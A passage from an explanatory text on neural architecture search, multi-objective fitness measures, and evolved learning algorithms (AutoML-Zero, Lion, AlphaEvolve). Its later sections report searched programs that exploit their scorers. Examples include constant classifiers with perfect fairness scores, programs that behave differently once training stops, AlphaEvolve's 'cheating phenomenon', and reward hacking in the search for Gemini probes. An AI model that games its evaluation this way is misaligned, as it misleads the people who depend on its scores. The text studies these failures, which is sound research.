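| MobileNetV3-like | about $10^{43}$ | 71.7 | 74.6 | 76.6 |

TuNAS's lead over random search grew from about one point in the first search space to two in the second. Drawing 250 random architectures instead of 50 added only 0.2 or 0.3 points, too little to close the gap. The third space uses newer building blocks and a faster speed target, so only the first two can be compared cleanly. TuNAS hardly improved between those two, and its lead doubled mainly because random search did worse in the larger space.

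The first space also shows how hard it is to separate the effect of the space from that of the search. Its designers fixed the layer widths by hand to resemble those of MnasNet. Letting the widths vary lowered the average for randomly sampled architectures by two points. Some of the apparent quality of the space therefore came from an earlier search that used more compute.

TuNAS is also evidence against abandoning weight sharing. Bender and colleagues first train all the options together, and they don't start updating the choice of architecture until a quarter of the way through the search, when the shared weights are reasonably well trained. These warm-ups account for nearly half of the gain from searching in the second space.

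The best-controlled evidence for evolution still comes from NAS-Bench-101, on which Ying and colleagues ran each search method 500 times. Regularized evolution pulled ahead of random search after about 25 architectures. It reached random search's final accuracy about five times faster and kept improving. In 100 further runs per method, removing the oldest member of the population worked better than removing the worst, and both beat random search. The comparison slightly favors evolution, because Ying and colleagues tuned its population and tournament sizes, while random search has nothing to tune.

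The table also shows why mutation helps here. A random draw finds one of the top cells about once in 50,000 tries. But architectures up to about six changes apart have similar accuracies, and 35 percent of the space lies within six changes of a top cell. A parent's accuracy therefore helps predict its children's accuracy, and random search doesn't use this information. *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* describes a way to use it without evolution. The method trains a set of random architectures, fits a model that predicts accuracy from the design, and then trains only the most promising of many new random draws. On NAS-Bench-101, it needed less than a twentieth as many trained architectures as regularized evolution.

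Recent work has not settled whether architecture search generally beats random search. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a survey, states that under a fixed budget random search often matches or beats structured methods. The reason it gives, that only a few settings matter much, supports random search over grid search but does not settle how random search compares with evolution. Results also depend on whether the budgets are really equal. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, audited their own automatic model-selection system for tabular data, which had seemed to beat two established rivals. It had used a median of 120 seconds in a 60-second contest and had picked its winning models using the test data. After they corrected both faults, the share of datasets it won fell from 59.4 to 34.3 percent. Selecting on the test data accounted for 4.8 points of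 the drop, and the extra compute accounted for most of the rest. The system is itself a guided random search, so unequal budgets can inflate the results of random search as well as those of its rivals.

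## Adding speed, size and fairness to the score

Most of the searches described so far scored candidates on accuracy alone. An image classifier on a phone also has to process an image within a fraction of a second and fit in the phone's memory, and accuracy tends to fall as networks get faster or smaller. Researchers who care about several of these goals have to change the fitness measure, usually in one of three ways.

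A hard constraint sets a limit, such as 80 milliseconds per image, and the search selects for accuracy among the candidates that meet it. A weighted sum or product combines all the measurements into one number, so the designers must decide beforehand how much accuracy a millisecond is worth. A Pareto search postpones that decision. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every measurement and better on at least one. The search keeps every candidate that no other dominates, a set called the Pareto front, and a person chooses among them afterwards.

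NSGA-II, a widely used evolutionary algorithm for Pareto search, ranks the population in fronts. The first front contains the candidates that no other candidate dominates. The algorithm sets these aside, finds the next front among the rest in the same way, and repeats until it has ranked the whole population. Within a front, it selects first the candidates whose scores lie far from the others, which spreads the population along the trade-off.

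### The MnasNet reward

A well-known weighted product comes from *MnasNet* (2018), which describes a search at Google for phone-sized image classifiers. The score of a model $m$ is

$$\mathrm{ACC}(m)\times\left[\frac{\mathrm{LAT}(m)}{T}\right]^{w},\qquad w=-0.07$$

where ACC is its accuracy, LAT is its latency (the time it takes to classify an image on a real phone), and $T$ is the target latency. The exponent comes from an observation that doubling the latency usually bought about 5 percent more accuracy in relative terms. Two such networks should score the same, so $1.05\times 2^{w}=1$, which gives $w\approx-0.07$.

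Suppose the target is 80 milliseconds. A network with 75 percent accuracy at 80 milliseconds scores 0.750. One with 76 percent accuracy at 120 milliseconds scores $0.76\times1.5^{-0.07}\approx0.739$, which is lower even though the network is more accurate. It would need about 77.2 percent accuracy to match the first network's score, and a network that took 160 milliseconds would need about 78.7 percent. The table adds two more invented networks and compares the three ways of scoring.

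| Network | Accuracy | Latency | Hard limit of 80 ms | Weighted product | On the Pareto front? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 80 ms | 0.750 | 0.750 | Yes |
| B | 76% | 120 ms | Excluded | 0.739 | Yes |
| C | 74% | 100 ms | Excluded | 0.729 | No, A dominates it |
| D | 72% | 40 ms | 0.720 | 0.756 | Yes |

A wins under the hard limit and D wins under the product, because the product keeps rising as latency falls below the target. The target doesn't affect which candidate wins, because $[\mathrm{LAT}/T]^{w}=\mathrm{LAT}^{w}\times T^{-w}$, so changing $T$ multiplies every score by the same constant. The Google search did sample most of its models around its actual target of 75 milliseconds, but that may be because the researchers had built the search space around MobileNetV2, which also takes 75 milliseconds.

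The same researchers approximated a hard limit by setting $w$ to 0 below the target and −1 above it. This made the search concentrate on fast models. When they set $w$ to −0.07 both below and above the target, the search covered models from under 40 to over 110 milliseconds.

They searched with reinforcement learning and sampled about 8,000 models. The formula uses only each candidate's accuracy and latency, so it works with any search method, and they expected evolution to do as well.

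Adding latency to the score improved both speed and accuracy only after the search space changed too. In the NASNet space of Zoph and colleagues, it cut latency from 183 to 100 milliseconds but lowered accuracy from 74.0 to 72.0 percent. A new space let different parts of a network use different layers. Searching it with the same score found a network with 75.2 percent accuracy at 78 milliseconds.

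### Operation counts and measured latency

Earlier searches often used the number of multiply-add operations as a stand-in for speed, because counting them takes far less effort than timing a network on a phone. *MnasNet* shows with measurements that this count can be a very poor predictor of actual speed.

| Network | Operations (millions) | Latency on a Pixel phone | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
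| MobileNetV2, enlarged | 585 | 143 ms | 74.7% |
| MobileNetV1 | 575 | 113 ms | 70.6% |
| NASNet-A | 564 | 183 ms | 74.0% |
| AmoebaNet-A | 555 | 190 ms | 74.5% |
| MnasNet-A1 | 312 | 78 ms | 75.2% |

Among the first four networks, the one with the fewest operations is the slowest. This is probably because the cells in NASNet-A and AmoebaNet-A have many parallel branches, and a phone spends time moving intermediate results between the branches. The search behind AmoebaNet may have favored networks that trained quickly on the machines it used, but this speed evidently did not carry over to a phone.

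Even accuracy can change on the device, because programs often round a network's weights to 8-bit integers to save memory. In *Device-First Feedback* (2026), a language model writes complete training specifications for image classifiers, and the researchers convert every candidate to 8 bits and time it on a physical phone. GPU accuracy and the score on the phone diverged, so selecting by GPU accuracy would have favored the wrong candidates.

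### Evolution with several scores

Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2018), in *Efficient Multi-objective Neural Architecture Search via Lamarckian Evolution*, object to fixing the weight of each objective in advance, since one trade-off may not suit every application. Their algorithm, LEMONADE, uses the current Pareto front as its population. In the main experiment, it minimized error on two image datasets, number of parameters, number of operations and inference time.

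The last three scores take little compute to measure, whereas error requires training. In each generation, the program therefore creates many children, computes these three scores for each, and mostly trains the children that would fill gaps in the front. Inheritance is Lamarckian, meaning that children start with their parents' trained weights, and most mutations that enlarge a network leave its output unchanged at first. After five days on 16 GPUs, the front had about 300 networks. It is this large partly because the program uses five scores, and each added score gives a candidate another way to avoid being dominated.

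In a separate run that scored networks only on error and size, Elsken and colleagues compared LEMONADE with random search over the same number of networks. They retrained all the final networks in the same way.

| Weights, random search | Error, random search | Weights, LEMONADE | Error, LEMONADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48,000 | 10.0% | 47,000 | 8.9% |
| 180,000 | 6.3% | 190,000 | 5.5% |
| 1.2 million | 5.3% | 882,000 | 4.6% |
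| 2.0 million | 4.4% | 3.4 million | 3.6% |

The first three rows are the most informative, because LEMONADE's network in the last row is much larger. The gains are substantial compared with those in the NASNet-like spaces, as expected given that the designers had hardly pruned this space.

Real and colleagues mostly kept size and speed out of the fitness measure and dealt with them by hand. They evolved AmoebaNet-B for accuracy on the Google chips that would run the final network, then took the 100 most accurate models across a range of sizes, enlarged them, and kept the best. For AmoebaNet-D, they looked at which mutations were still raising fitness late in a search, made more changes of that kind by hand, and tuned the result for training speed. Thanks in good part to this manual work, AmoebaNet-D won Stanford's DAWNBench competition for the lowest training cost, reaching a set accuracy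 on ImageNet for $49.30. The runner-up, a hand-designed ResNet on the same hardware, was 16 percent behind.

Population-based training can use Pareto ranking too. Dushatskiy, Chebykin and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Objective Population Based Training*, trained 32 networks at a time, with a selection round every two epochs. They measured each method by hypervolume, the area between its Pareto front and a fixed point worse than every candidate on the front, so a larger area means better trade-offs. With accuracy and resistance to deliberately misleading images as the two scores, the method reached a hypervolume of 35.4 on CIFAR-10, against 33.8 for random search. It beat random search on all nine problems they tried. On the CIFAR-10 test data, selecting on accuracy alone reached only 24.5, against 35.0 for the multi-objective method, because the resulting networks were easy to mislead.

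### Language models and an unscored cache

*STAR* (Thomas, Parnichkun and colleagues, 2024), from Liquid AI, evolved language-model architectures. Each genotype lists 24 operations and specifies which of them share weights or intermediate results. NSGA-II evolved 16 genotypes for 18 generations, using crossover and mutation.

They ran separate searches. One scored networks on perplexity alone, another on perplexity and the number of weights, and another on perplexity and cache size. The cache is the memory in which a model stores intermediate results for the text it has already read. With standard attention, the operation that relates each word to earlier ones, the cache grows with the length of the text. Each evolved row below covers four networks.

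| Networks | Weights (millions) | Cache (MB) | Average benchmark accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 85 | 150 | 48.8 |
| Hand-designed hybrid | 80 | 25 | 49.5 |
| Evolved for perplexity | 78–80 | 82–120 | 50.8–51.0 |
| Evolved for perplexity and size | 70–74 | 63–151 | 49.7–50.4 |
| Evolved for perplexity and cache | 75–83 | 16–23 | 49.5–50.2 |

The networks evolved for small size had caches 2.5 to 6 times as large as the hybrid's, and the two with the fewest weights had the largest caches of the four. Their score did not penalize cache size. When cache size was added to the score, the caches shrank to less than the hybrid's, but the accuracy advantage over the hybrid mostly disappeared.

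A larger version, with 1.1 billion weights, still had a smaller cache (86 MB) than a hybrid of the same size (136 MB) or a transformer (805 MB), and it matched the hybrid's accuracy. The main comparisons are with hand-designed networks, so they do not show how much selection improved on random search in this space.

More recent searches score latency directly. *Nemotron-Flash* (Fu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used aging evolution with a hard constraint, so that only architectures within a latency target could become parents. Fitness was perplexity after a short training run, which gave a ranking that had a correlation of 0.89 with the ranking after full training. The evolved network averaged 51.0 percent on reasoning tests, a small gain over the 50.4 percent for the best of six simpler designs scaled to about the same latency. One of the six had 889 million weights and ran slightly faster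 than another with 601 million, so counting weights would have ranked their speeds wrongly.

*LLMForge* (2026) applies NSGA-II to language models for small devices, scoring them on loss, latency and energy use. When it also searched over the chip's design, it found networks that beat an existing model with 360 million weights on all three. In *LLM-NAS*, Zhu and Zhang (2025) had a language model propose the mutations. The model kept suggesting networks from the same part of the search space, so they divided the space by complexity and made the search cover every part. They report up to 54 percent lower latency than earlier methods at similar accuracy.

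### Fairness as a score

In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022) added fairness between men and women as a criterion in a search for face recognition networks. They first trained 29 existing architectures with various settings, 355 runs in all. For each photo, they counted how many photos of other people the network rated as more similar to it than another photo of the same person. The rank disparity is the difference between the average counts for men and women. Among reasonably accurate networks, its correlation with error was only 0.11 on one dataset and 0.29 on the other, so picking the most accurate network was not a reliable way to get a fair one.

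They then used Bayesian optimization to search 729 architectures together with training settings, scoring candidates by error and rank disparity. On the larger dataset, the chosen network had an error of 3.66 percent and a disparity of 0.23, compared with 3.56 percent and 0.27 for the best hand-designed network. The search therefore gave up a little accuracy for a somewhat smaller disparity. The apparent advantage of such searches also depends on the fairness measure, as a comparison with one network from NSGA-II shows.

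| Search method | Error | Rank disparity | Gap between the sexes' error rates | Ratio measure (lower is fairer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimization | 3.7% | 0.23 | 3.0 points | 0.58 |
| NSGA-II | 13.2% | 0.60 | 8.6 points | 0.49 |

These figures imply that the first network fails on about 2 percent of photos of one sex and 5 percent of the other, and the NSGA-II network on about 9 and 17.5 percent. The NSGA-II network is fairer by the ratio, yet it is worse for both men and women. A search that scored the ratio alone would have preferred it. (With one network per method, this says little about whether Bayesian optimization generally beats evolution.)

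Dooley and colleagues also tested their networks on data labeled by race and age, which the search had not scored, and found smaller gaps than in existing networks on all five of their fairness measures. This is encouraging, but the networks were also more accurate on the age dataset, and gaps tend to shrink when networks make fewer errors.

### Whether a second score prevents exploitation

A candidate that exploits one score can survive even when it is also judged on another. In the fairness experiments of Dushatskiy and colleagues, networks predicted whether people had labeled a face attractive, and the fairness score was the difference between the average predictions for men and women. Many networks in the population ended up giving the same answer for every photo. Such a network is useless as a classifier, but its difference is exactly zero, which is a perfect fairness score.

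Scoring accuracy as well as fairness did not remove these networks. Nothing can beat a perfect fairness score, so only a network that was equally fair and more accurate could dominate them. The preference for candidates far from the others probably also helped keep them, since they sit at the extreme end of the trade-off. The researchers tried ranking any network no more accurate than a constant answer below all the others. This reduced the number of useless networks but improved the hypervolume only slightly, and they left the rule out of their main experiments.

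A network can also survive just by being small, because a Pareto search always keeps the smallest network it finds, however inaccurate. Elsken and colleagues limited this by requiring every network to have at least three convolutions with a minimum number of filters.

The weighted product in *MnasNet* is much harder to exploit in this way. A network that guessed at random among ImageNet's thousand classes would have to run about $10^{41}$ times as fast as one with 75 percent accuracy to match its score. But this depends on latency never reaching zero. If the formula used the fairness gap instead of latency, a constant classifier, which has a gap of zero, would get an infinite score.

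## AutoML-Zero and later searches for learning algorithms

The searches described so far kept gradient descent as the inner loop and evolved other things, such as hyperparameters, a reward or an architecture. An outer loop can also evolve the learning procedure itself. Samy Bengio, Yoshua Bengio and Jocelyn Cloutier tried this in 1994 on a network of four neurons. They supplied the network and its gradients and evolved only the formula that updates the weights, building it from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

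Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) supplied neither in *AutoML-Zero*. The candidates in their search are computer programs, and the main experiment starts with programs that contain no instructions.

### Programs built from school mathematics

Each program has three functions. *Setup* runs once, before training. *Predict* receives the features of one example and computes a prediction. *Learn* receives the correct label and can change the numbers stored in memory. The search scores a program as follows:

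1. Fill the memory with zeros and run Setup.
2. For each training example, run Predict and then Learn.
3. For each validation example, run Predict alone and compare the prediction with the label.
4. Repeat on several tasks and take the median accuracy as the fitness.

The memory holds single numbers, vectors and matrices. A program's weights are whatever stored numbers Learn changes and Predict uses. Each instruction applies one of 65 operations, which Real and colleagues took from the part of a typical school curriculum that comes before calculus. The operations include arithmetic, trigonometry, matrix multiplication and random number generation, but not derivatives, so a program that uses gradients must calculate them itself.

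Each task is to tell apart two of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. To make scoring fast, the researchers used a random matrix to compress each image from 3,072 numbers to between 8 and 256. With 45 pairs of classes and 100 random matrices per pair, there were 4,500 tasks. The search used 36 pairs, and the researchers used the other nine to choose among the winners of separate runs. They did not use the CIFAR-10 test images until the end.

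The outer loop is the aging evolution used for AmoebaNet, with tournaments of ten. A mutation inserts or deletes an instruction, rewrites a whole function at random, or changes one argument of one instruction. A processor core gets through 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second, partly because of these additions to the basic search:

- Migration: each worker process evolves its own population and regularly swaps half of it for programs drawn from all the workers.
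- Duplicate detection: many mutations have no effect, for example because no later instruction reads the result. The search runs each new program on a few examples, turns its 20 predictions into a fingerprint, and reuses the stored score if the fingerprint is already known.
- Mixed data: half the workers score programs on handwritten digits from MNIST.
- Hurdles: the search stops training any program whose accuracy falls below the top quarter of the population.

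The researchers added these one at a time in a restricted version of the search, with 30 runs per row. A plain two-layer network scored 75.0 percent on the same tasks.

| Search | Average accuracy of each run's best program | Runs that beat the plain network |
|---|---|---|
| Basic evolution | 70.3% | 0% |
| + migration | 70.7% | 0% |
| + duplicate detection | 72.4% | 13% |
| + mixed data | 72.9% | 27% |
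| + hurdles | 73.8% | 53% |

Scoring programs only on MNIST tasks, without hurdles, gave 72.0 percent accuracy and no successes. MNIST tasks helped when added to the CIFAR-10 tasks but could not replace them.

### How rare learning programs are

Random search did well in the architecture spaces because people had designed them to contain many good architectures. To measure how much rarer good programs are in AutoML-Zero's space, Real and colleagues started with an easy problem, fitting data in which the label is a weighted sum of eight features. They allowed only the necessary operations and made each function the same length as in a known solution. Even so, only about one random program in 10 million did better than a hand-written linear regressor trained by gradient descent.

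Evolution was five times more efficient than random search. Each evolution run tested 10,000 programs and counted as at most one success, and about one run in 200 succeeded. The gap widened as the tasks got harder, and on nonlinear data random search found nothing. Evolution can build on a program that solves part of a problem, while random search has to draw every necessary instruction at once.

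### One task or a hundred

AutoML-Zero labeled its nonlinear data with a "teacher", a two-layer neural network with random weights. When it scored programs on a single task, evolution produced the teacher's prediction formula with the teacher's weights written in as constants. Such a program scores perfectly but cannot learn. The fitness measure did not favor learning, because the correct weights were the same in every evaluation.

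With up to 100 tasks, each with its own teacher, a program could no longer succeed by storing weights, because one teacher's weights would do well on one task but hardly change the median over 100. The best program instead started with nearly blank weights and learned them by backpropagation, the usual way of calculating a network's gradients layer by layer. In the table, $x$ denotes the features, $y$ the label, $M$ and $w$ the first- and second-layer weights, and $\eta$ the learning rate.

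| Function | Instruction | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | `m1 = gaussian(-1e-10, 9e-09)` | Draws first-layer weights $M$, all almost zero |
| Setup | `s3 = 4.1` | Sets the learning rate $\eta$ |
| Setup | `v4 = gaussian(-0.033, 0.01)` | Draws second-layer weights $w$ |
| Predict | `v6 = dot(m1, v0)` | Computes the hidden values $h = Mx$ |
| Predict | `v7 = maximum(0, v6)` | Replaces negative hidden values with zero |
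| Predict | `s1 = dot(v7, v4)` | Computes the prediction $\hat{y}$ |
| Learn | `v3 = heaviside(v6, 1.0)` | Marks each hidden unit 1 if active and 0 if not |
| Learn | `s1 = s0 - s1` | Computes the error $e = y - \hat{y}$ |
| Learn | `s2 = s1 * s3` | Multiplies the error by the learning rate |
| Learn | `v2 = s2 * v3` | Assigns that amount to every active unit |
| Learn | `v3 = v2 * v4` | Multiplies by $w$, which carries the error back to the first layer |
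| Learn | `m0 = outer(v3, v0)` | Multiplies by the features to get the change in $M$ |
| Learn | `m1 = m1 + m0` | Updates $M$ |
| Learn | `v4 = v2 + v4` | Updates $w$ |

Gradient descent on half the squared error would make these changes:

$$M \leftarrow M+\eta e\,(w\circ \mathbb{1}[h>0])\,x^{\top},\qquad w\leftarrow w+\eta e\,\max(0,h)$$

where $\circ$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The evolved update of $M$ matches the first formula exactly. It also uses the old value of $w$, as it should, because the program updates $w$ last. The update of $w$ is only approximate, since it adds $\eta e$ for every active unit and ignores how active the unit was. If a unit's hidden value is 0.5, the correct change is $0.5\,\eta e$ and the program makes a change twice as large. The change still goes in the right direction, because hidden values that pass the cutoff are never negative. The learning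 rate of 4.1 is far above what people normally use, and probably suits few tasks besides these.

### Evolving on pictures

The next experiment removed most of these restrictions. Programs started empty, Predict and Learn could use 58 operations, and 10,000 workers ran for five days. On pairs of classes that the search had not used, the final program beat a two-layer network trained by gradient descent in 13 of 20 runs. The researchers tested the best program on full-size images against two hand-designed baselines. They spent as much compute tuning the baselines as they did finding and tuning the evolved program. All the tasks in this table have two classes.

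| Data | Linear classifier | Two-layer network | Best evolved program |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.65% | 82.22% | 84.06% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 59.58% | 85.14% | 88.12% |
| Small ImageNet pictures | 76.44% | 78.44% | 80.78% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 97.90% | 98.21% | 98.60% |

The gain held on three datasets not used in the search, so luck in selection is unlikely to explain it. The result is modest for image classification. AmoebaNet-A classified images into all ten CIFAR-10 classes with about 97 percent accuracy, but it used convolutions, which this search space could not easily express.

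The evolved program relied on four known techniques. To measure each one's contribution, Real and colleagues removed it, retuned the constants, and recorded the drop in validation accuracy. Removing the noise added to the input lowered accuracy by 0.16 points. The drop was 1.20 points without scaling every gradient to the same length, and 1.46 without the formula that multiplies pairs of features together. Accuracy fell most, by 4.11 points, when the program used its latest weights instead of the sum of all the weights it had held during training.

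#### Different weights for validation

The program uses this sum for predictions only during validation. Let $W_t$ be the weights after training step $t$ and $W'=\sum_t W_t$ their running total. At the end of every call, Predict overwrites its working weights with $W'$. During training, Learn runs after each Predict call and restores $W_t$, so each prediction uses the current weights. During validation, Learn never runs, so every prediction after the first uses $W'$.

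A sum works as well as an average because, with two classes, the answer depends only on the sign of the output. Averaging weights is a standard way to reduce the influence of the last few examples, and its benefit carried over to new data.

The template has no explicit signal that training is over, but a program can behave differently once calls to Learn stop. This was useful in this case, but it would also let a program behave differently in training and under evaluation in ways its designers would not want.

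#### Constants that fit only the search tasks

Some programs contained a more damaging shortcut, calculating the learning rate as the length of a vector in memory because that length happened to be a good value on the small search tasks. If the entries of a vector keep the same typical size, its length grows with the square root of their number. Going from 16 features to 3,072 would make the learning rate about 14 times as large, and accuracy could collapse.

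The researchers read the evolved code, found the lines responsible, and replaced the calculation with a constant they could tune. This restored the accuracy, but it took a lot of human time, and nobody automated it. They also had to retune every program's constants before the final test. The best program had only three constants, and a few hundred random trials were enough to tune them.

### Adapting to the kind of task

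Another set of experiments started the search from the evolved two-layer network and used tasks with a particular difficulty. Each condition had 30 runs, plus 30 control runs without the difficulty.

| Difficulty | Change that evolved | Runs with it | Control runs with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 80 training examples | Random noise added to the hidden values | 8 | 0 |
| Only 10 passes over the data | A learning rate that falls during training | 30 | 3 |
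| Ten classes in place of two | A learning rate computed from the average weight | 24 | 0 |

Adding noise to the hidden values is known to help prevent a model from memorizing a small dataset, and lowering the learning rate during training is known to help it train quickly. One program lowered its learning rate by replacing it with its own arctangent after every example. Starting from 0.37, the rate falls to about 0.12 after 100 examples and 0.014 after 8,000, when training ends. Nobody knows why the third change helps.

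The controls make this better evidence of adaptation than a single striking program would be. The result for small datasets is the weakest of the three, since 22 of the 30 runs did not find the noise. These experiments also began with a working learner, so they show that evolution can modify a learning algorithm, which is much easier than producing one.

### How much was built in

According to the supplement to *AutoML-Zero*, the search in its backpropagation experiment started from random programs of fixed length, although the paper describes its neural networks as coming from empty programs.

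| | Backpropagation experiment | Picture experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Starting programs | Random | Empty |
| Operations allowed in Learn | 8 | 58 |
| Instructions in Predict | Exactly 3 | Up to 21 |
| Instructions in Learn | Exactly 9 | Up to 45 |
| Source of the labels | A two-layer network | People |

In the backpropagation experiment, the eight operations available in Learn are exactly the ones a two-layer network needs for gradient descent. They include the step function, which is the derivative of the cutoff at zero. The data came from a network of the same form, so the researchers knew that a good program existed. Evolution had to find which instructions to use, in what order, and which memory cells to connect. This is still difficult, since random search failed at it, but it is a much smaller task than inventing backpropagation.

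The picture experiment is the better test of discovery because its operations favor neural networks much less and its best program is a different kind of model. The template still supplied a good deal, including the idea of changing memory after the correct answer is revealed, the order of training and validation, and vectors and matrices that match the size of the input. It also had programs process one example at a time, which ruled out methods that work on batches. Because it had no loops, evolution would have to build each layer of a deep network separately.

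I therefore credit evolution with assembling known learning techniques from arithmetic, given a template for learning and many small tasks to train on. *AutoML-Zero* did not produce an algorithm competitive with the best human-designed methods. Later projects came closer by starting with more already built in.

### Losses and update rules for reinforcement learning

In 2021, John Co-Reyes and colleagues at Google evolved loss functions for reinforcement learning, while still training the agents by gradient descent. Each candidate was a graph of simple operations that computed a loss, and its fitness was how well agents learned with it on small control problems and grid worlds. Starting from scratch, the search rediscovered the standard temporal-difference loss. This loss is the square of $\delta$, the gap between the agent's estimate of its future reward and a later estimate based on one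 more step of experience.

When the search started from DQN, an established algorithm that uses this loss, one of the best results was

$$\delta^2+0.1\,Q(s,a)$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the agent's estimate for the action it took. DQN tends to overestimate future rewards, and the extra term pushes its estimates down. The new loss also worked well on Atari games, which the search had not used.

Gradient descent can also search for such rules. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at DeepMind trained a population of agents in many environments and used gradient descent, without mutation or selection, to adjust the neural network that served as the agents' learning rule. According to Metoyer's summary, the rule surpassed existing rules on Atari and outperformed several algorithms on benchmarks not used to discover it. Gradients make such a search efficient, but people cannot easily read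 the resulting rule. An evolved program is easier to inspect, simplify and move to a new system.

### Lion and selection on larger tasks

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, searched for a better optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. They wanted a rule that would work on the largest models of the time, so they gave the search much more help than *AutoML-Zero* had. Each candidate program receives the gradient, and every population starts as copies of AdamW, a widely used optimizer.

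AdamW keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and a running average $v$ of its square, and moves each weight in proportion to $m/\sqrt{v}$. The evolved program replaces $\sqrt{v}$ with $\sqrt{m^2}$. Since $m/\sqrt{m^2}$ is always 1 or −1, the program moves every weight by the same amount and uses the average gradient only to choose the direction. It also saves memory because it doesn't need to store $v$.

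It updates its stored average in two steps, with weights of 0.899 and 1.109. Multiplied out, these keep 99.7 percent of the old average and add 0.3 percent of the new gradient. The researchers rounded the numbers and deleted unnecessary instructions, including a clipping step and an arcsine. The result is Lion:

$$u=\mathrm{sign}(0.1\,g+0.9\,m),\qquad m\leftarrow 0.01\,g+0.99\,m,\qquad w\leftarrow w-\eta\,(u+\lambda w)$$

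where $g$ is the gradient and $\lambda$ controls a pull of the weights toward zero.

Chen and colleagues compared their search with two baselines, each given four times as much compute. The first, a random search over 2 million programs, found nothing as good as AdamW on a small task. The second let evolution change only the constants in AdamW. Five runs of the full search clearly beat both, so much of the gain must have come from changing the structure of the program.

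The greater difficulty was that the fitness tasks finished within 20 minutes on one chip, while the intended uses could be over 10,000 times larger. Fitness kept rising as a search went on, but performance on a task about 500 times larger than the fitness tasks eventually began to fall. The decline began 15 percent of the way through one run and 90 percent of the way through another. Across 50 runs, those with a later decline tended to produce programs that worked better on large tasks.

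The researchers used funnel selection to address this. They collected programs with high fitness, tested them on a series of tasks with larger models and longer training, and kept those that continued to do well. This scores programs on held-out tasks, much as a validation set scores a model on held-out examples.

Lion did well on the large tasks. In one system that matches images with text, replacing the existing optimizer with Lion raised accuracy on ImageNet from 85.7 to 88.3 percent without any training on ImageNet labels, above the previous record of 86.3. When the system was also trained on those labels, accuracy rose only from 90.9 to 91.1 percent. The improvement over AdamW was not statistically significant on some large language and image-text datasets, and it was smaller with small batches. *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) adds that the abrupt jump between −1 and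 1 in Lion's updates can keep some models from converging, and describes a variant that uses a smooth arctangent instead.

A small search by Marfinetz (2025), in *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers*, also produced a rule that uses the sign of the gradient. Marfinetz takes this as independent evidence for Lion's approach, but the evidence is weak because the sign was one of seven ready-made terms the search could choose from. On CIFAR-10, the evolved optimizer scored 0.697 to Adam's 0.647 on the selection measure, which included test accuracy. The evolved optimizer also has its own learning-rate schedule, and its Adam-style term takes steps more than four times as large as Adam's usual ones. Marfinetz reports no tuning of the baselines, so a better step size could account for much of the lead.

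### Language models as the source of mutations

AutoML-Zero and the search for Lion used random mutations, most of which were useless. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model to write the mutations. A person provides a starting program and a function that scores programs. The language model receives earlier programs with their scores and proposes edits. The system then runs the edited program and stores it with its score for later rounds.

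One application, which has the same two loops as the other cases, searches for ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications by the standard method and 49 by applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method recursively. Finding a method that needs fewer amounts to splitting a three-dimensional table of numbers into as few simple pieces as possible, with one multiplication per piece. The inner loop looks for the pieces by gradient descent. The outer loop edits the gradient descent program, whose fitness depends on how few pieces it needs and how often it succeeds from different random starts.

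AlphaEvolve started from a program that used Adam and a plain measure of error. After 15 mutations, the program used AdamW, smaller starting values, added noise, and a penalty that pushed the numbers toward whole and half values. Programs evolved this way improved on the best known results for 14 sizes of matrix multiplication. They included a method for multiplying 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in 56 years.

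Novikov and colleagues also tested whether the evolutionary loop mattered by giving the language model the same starting program every time. This version, the closest equivalent of random search, did clearly worse on both matrix multiplication and a sphere-packing problem, with three runs per setting.

#### What the loop adds to the model

The language model's training data included text about AdamW, noise and penalties, so their appearance in an evolved program is no evidence that evolution discovered them. It is more useful to study which kinds of edit raise the score. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) recorded 121 runs of four openly available systems of this type on 16 problems. The most common edits changed numerical settings. Edits to the algorithm's structure were rarer, but each was more likely to raise the score.

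They then took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and tuned only the numbers in them, using Bayesian optimization with 24 evaluations. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best program of the entire run. On one geometry problem, the run reached a score of 0.521 after 100 rounds, while tuning an earlier program gave 0.886. About 30 percent of the lines added during a typical run were exact copies of lines deleted earlier from the same family of programs.

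This is consistent with the Lion experiment, where tuning the constants was not enough. AdamW's constants were already good after years of use, while a program in the middle of a run has had little tuning. But it suggests that a simpler optimizer could do much of these systems' work, and that a fair baseline should include a tuned version of an early program.

The results also depend on human expertise. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems and found that it always did much better when an expert in the problem wrote the instructions. In one search for small sets of points with a certain geometric property, telling the system that a much smaller set was possible, without explaining how, was enough for it to find sets of that size.

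Georgiev and colleagues usually needed at most a few hours to set up a problem for AlphaEvolve, while the mathematicians and scientists in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) worked for many months to find the constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions. These times may not be comparable, since the longer one includes working out what to ask for.

### Programs that exploit the scorer

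When a search allows almost any program, it can find programs that score well without solving the problem. Georgiev and colleagues call this the "cheating phenomenon". In one of their examples, a function must never be negative, but the scorer checks this at only a limited number of points, so a program can pass with a function that dips below zero between them. In other cases, the scorer relied on answers from a small, unreliable language model, and programs exploited its mistakes.

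The same problem appeared when researchers used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read the internal activity of a language model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports unintended reward hacking during the search. The evolved probes' improvement over the starting probe was also smaller on the test measures than expected from their scores during the search.

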